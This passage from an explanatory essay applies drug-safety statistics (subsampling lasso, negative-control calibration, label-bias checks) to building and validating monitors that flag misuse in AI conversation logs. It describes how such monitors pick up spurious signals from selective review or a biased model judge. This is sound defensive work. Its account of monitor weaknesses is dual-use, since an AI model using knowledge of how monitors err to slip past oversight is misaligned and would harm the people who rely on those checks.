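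*Class-imbalanced subsampling lasso algorithm for discovering adverse drug reactions* (Ahmed, Pariente and Tubert-Bitter, 2018) introduced the variant of stability selection described earlier, which oversamples reports that mention the event. In simulations, it produced fewer false discoveries and ran faster than ordinary subsampling. On the French data, it also retrieved more known side effects than a standard lasso or a common count-based method. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* describes a system that runs the same algorithm on patients' posts, which is the use closest to conversation logs.

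Courtois and colleagues later compared 14 methods on liver injury, which 25,187 of the reports mentioned. Their reference set came from a text search of US drug labels and a further check of the evidence that each drug causes the injury. It gave them 133 drugs known to harm the liver and 203 whose labels gave no sign of such harm. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | Drugs retained | Known positives found, of 133 | Known negatives retained, of 203 |
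|---|---|---|---|
| Class-imbalanced subsampling lasso | 109 | 46 | 2 |
| Adaptive lasso weighted by subsampling | 153 | 58 | 2 |
| Lasso with cross-validation | 220 | 74 | 5 |
| One test per drug, corrected | 249 | 69 | 13 |

The adaptive lasso in the second row is a single lasso fit with a separate penalty for each drug, lighter for drugs that the subsampling lasso selected more often. It found 12 more known positives than the subsampling lasso alone, without retaining more known negatives. Cross-validation found the most known positives and did much better here than in the simulations, where it made many false discoveries, but it still missed 59 of the 133 known positives. The subsampling lasso missed 87, about two-thirds, which suggests that a method built to avoid false selections can miss most of the real signals.

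The subsampling lasso retained 109 drugs. Of the 48 with known status, 2 were false positives. The other 61 were not in the reference set, so nobody knows how many of those were false. The low share of false positives among the 48 depends partly on the reference set, where 40% of the drugs were real positives. In the running example, only 1% of the signals might be real. If the same method kept 1% of 990 uninformative signals and 35% of ten real ones, it would retain about ten false signals and three or four real ones.

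Simulations with no real signals allow a direct count of false selections. In the supplement by Courtois and colleagues, the adaptive lasso in the table kept an average of 0.09 to 0.13 drugs in such simulations. A variant that weighted each drug by its individual association with the outcome kept an average of up to 9.64. The false discovery rate was low for both because the variant usually kept nothing and occasionally kept a great many, so the difference is visible only in E(V), the expected number of false selections.

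The analogy with AI logs fails in several places. Drugs have labels, trials and decades of literature behind them, but there is no public list of which log signals do and don't indicate misuse. Even in drug safety, Courtois and colleagues call the lack of large, reliable reference sets a major problem. A drug that damages the liver will still damage it next year, whereas people who misuse an AI system can change their wording once the old wording stops working. Logs have one advantage in that they also record ordinary use. Drug reporting databases hold only suspected reactions, so they can't show how many people took a drug without harm.

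### Calibrating against negative controls

Drug-safety researchers also correct their p-values using negative controls, which are drugs known not to cause the event under study. If a study design produces apparent effects for many of these drugs, the design is biased, and the size of those false effects shows by how much.

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, reproduced three published analyses and applied each design to dozens of negative controls. At the 5% level, 17 of 34 were significant under one design and 33 of 46 under each of the others. Their remedy, empirical calibration, works as follows:

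1. Estimate the effect of every negative control, on a log scale, with its standard error.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the underlying biases, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, allowing for the random error in each estimate.
3. For the drug of interest, with estimated effect y and standard error s, replace the usual y/s with (y − μ)/√(σ² + s²), and compute the p-value from that.

One of the analyses linked the antidepressant sertraline to bleeding in the upper digestive tract, with an odds ratio of 2.2 and a p-value below 0.001. On the log scale, y was 0.79 and s was about 0.07. But the negative controls had a mean of 0.90, an odds ratio of about 2.5, so sertraline's estimate was slightly lower than the average for drugs that don't cause bleeding. With σ at 0.35, its calibrated p-value was 0.71. After calibration, the numbers of significant negative controls fell to 2 of 34, 5 of 46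 and 3 of 46.

More data would not have helped, because it shrinks s but leaves μ and σ unchanged. This is a concern for very large logs, where s is tiny and almost any bias is statistically significant.

The bias can also cause more false positives than repeated testing does. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) studied the 2009 swine flu vaccine using 93 negative controls, which are outcomes the vaccine doesn't cause, such as a bruised toe, and tested the data every month for nine months. Comparing vaccinated people with past patients gave a false-positive rate of 28.0%. Correcting for the repeated tests reduced it to 18.3%, calibration alone to 10.8%, and the two together to 5.4%. Comparing the same people at different times gave a rate of only 4.3% without any correction. The researchers would not have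 known which design to trust without the negative controls.

Calibration causes more real effects to be missed, and Schuemie and colleagues expect the increase to be large. In the 2023 study's simulations, calibration often raised the share of real effects missed when the design was biased. The researchers could not measure this in the vaccine data, which included no known positives. Suitable ones were too hard to find because established side effects of vaccines are rare, their true size is uncertain, and doctors act to prevent them. Known misuse is similarly hard to use as a test because an operator that recognises a pattern will usually block it.

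Negative controls are hard to choose for logs. Schuemie and colleagues warn against using a completely random variable, because it has no bias to measure. That rules out the decoys described earlier. A team would need dozens of real properties that are unrelated to harm but open to the same biases as its candidates. Even politeness may not qualify. Rudeness doesn't make a request dangerous, but if people seeking malware are ruder than average, it still predicts harm, and a monitor could use it. Calibration removes that kind of association along with the bias, which suits drug researchers looking for causes but not a monitoring team looking for predictors.

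### When the label is wrong

Negative controls are more useful for the narrower question of whether the labels can be trusted. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains that a control can detect biased selection or faulty measurement if it shares that source of error with the variable of interest. None of the drug studies covers labels from a model judge, so applying negative controls to logs extends their reasoning.

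Selective review does the most damage when a team treats every unreviewed conversation as harmless. Suppose 10% of conversations are hostile, whether or not they are harmful, so that hostility carries no information. An existing monitor sends half of the hostile conversations to reviewers, and 1% of the others. The reviewers make no mistakes. Of the harmful conversations they find, the hostile share is

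(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 85%,

compared with about 10% in the rest of the traffic. Hostility now looks like a superb signal. It will appear in nearly every half-sample, pass on new accounts and pass again next month, because the monitor goes on choosing what the reviewers see. Shuffled labels and decoys won't expose it either.

In this example, the team can solve the problem by comparing harmful conversations only with harmless ones that reviewers also read, since 85% of those are hostile too. This works because hostility alone decides the chance of review. When user reports or a reviewer's curiosity also affect which conversations get reviewed, the comparison can create new associations. Reviewing a random sample would avoid this, but harmful conversations are too rare for that to be practical. A test that takes less work is to check whether the signal also works on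 harmful conversations found in an unrelated way, such as through a tip from another company.

A model judge that wrongly labels swearing as harmful, as in the earlier example, causes the same trouble without any selection. To test for this, the team can take conversations that several people agree are harmless, add the suspect property without changing the request, and submit both versions to the judge. If the verdict often changes, the signal at least partly reflects the judge's bias. The team should also have people label a sample of conversations without seeing the judge's verdict or the signal's value, and check whether the signal predicts their labels too. However, if these people also wrongly label swearing as harmful, the signal will still predict their labels.
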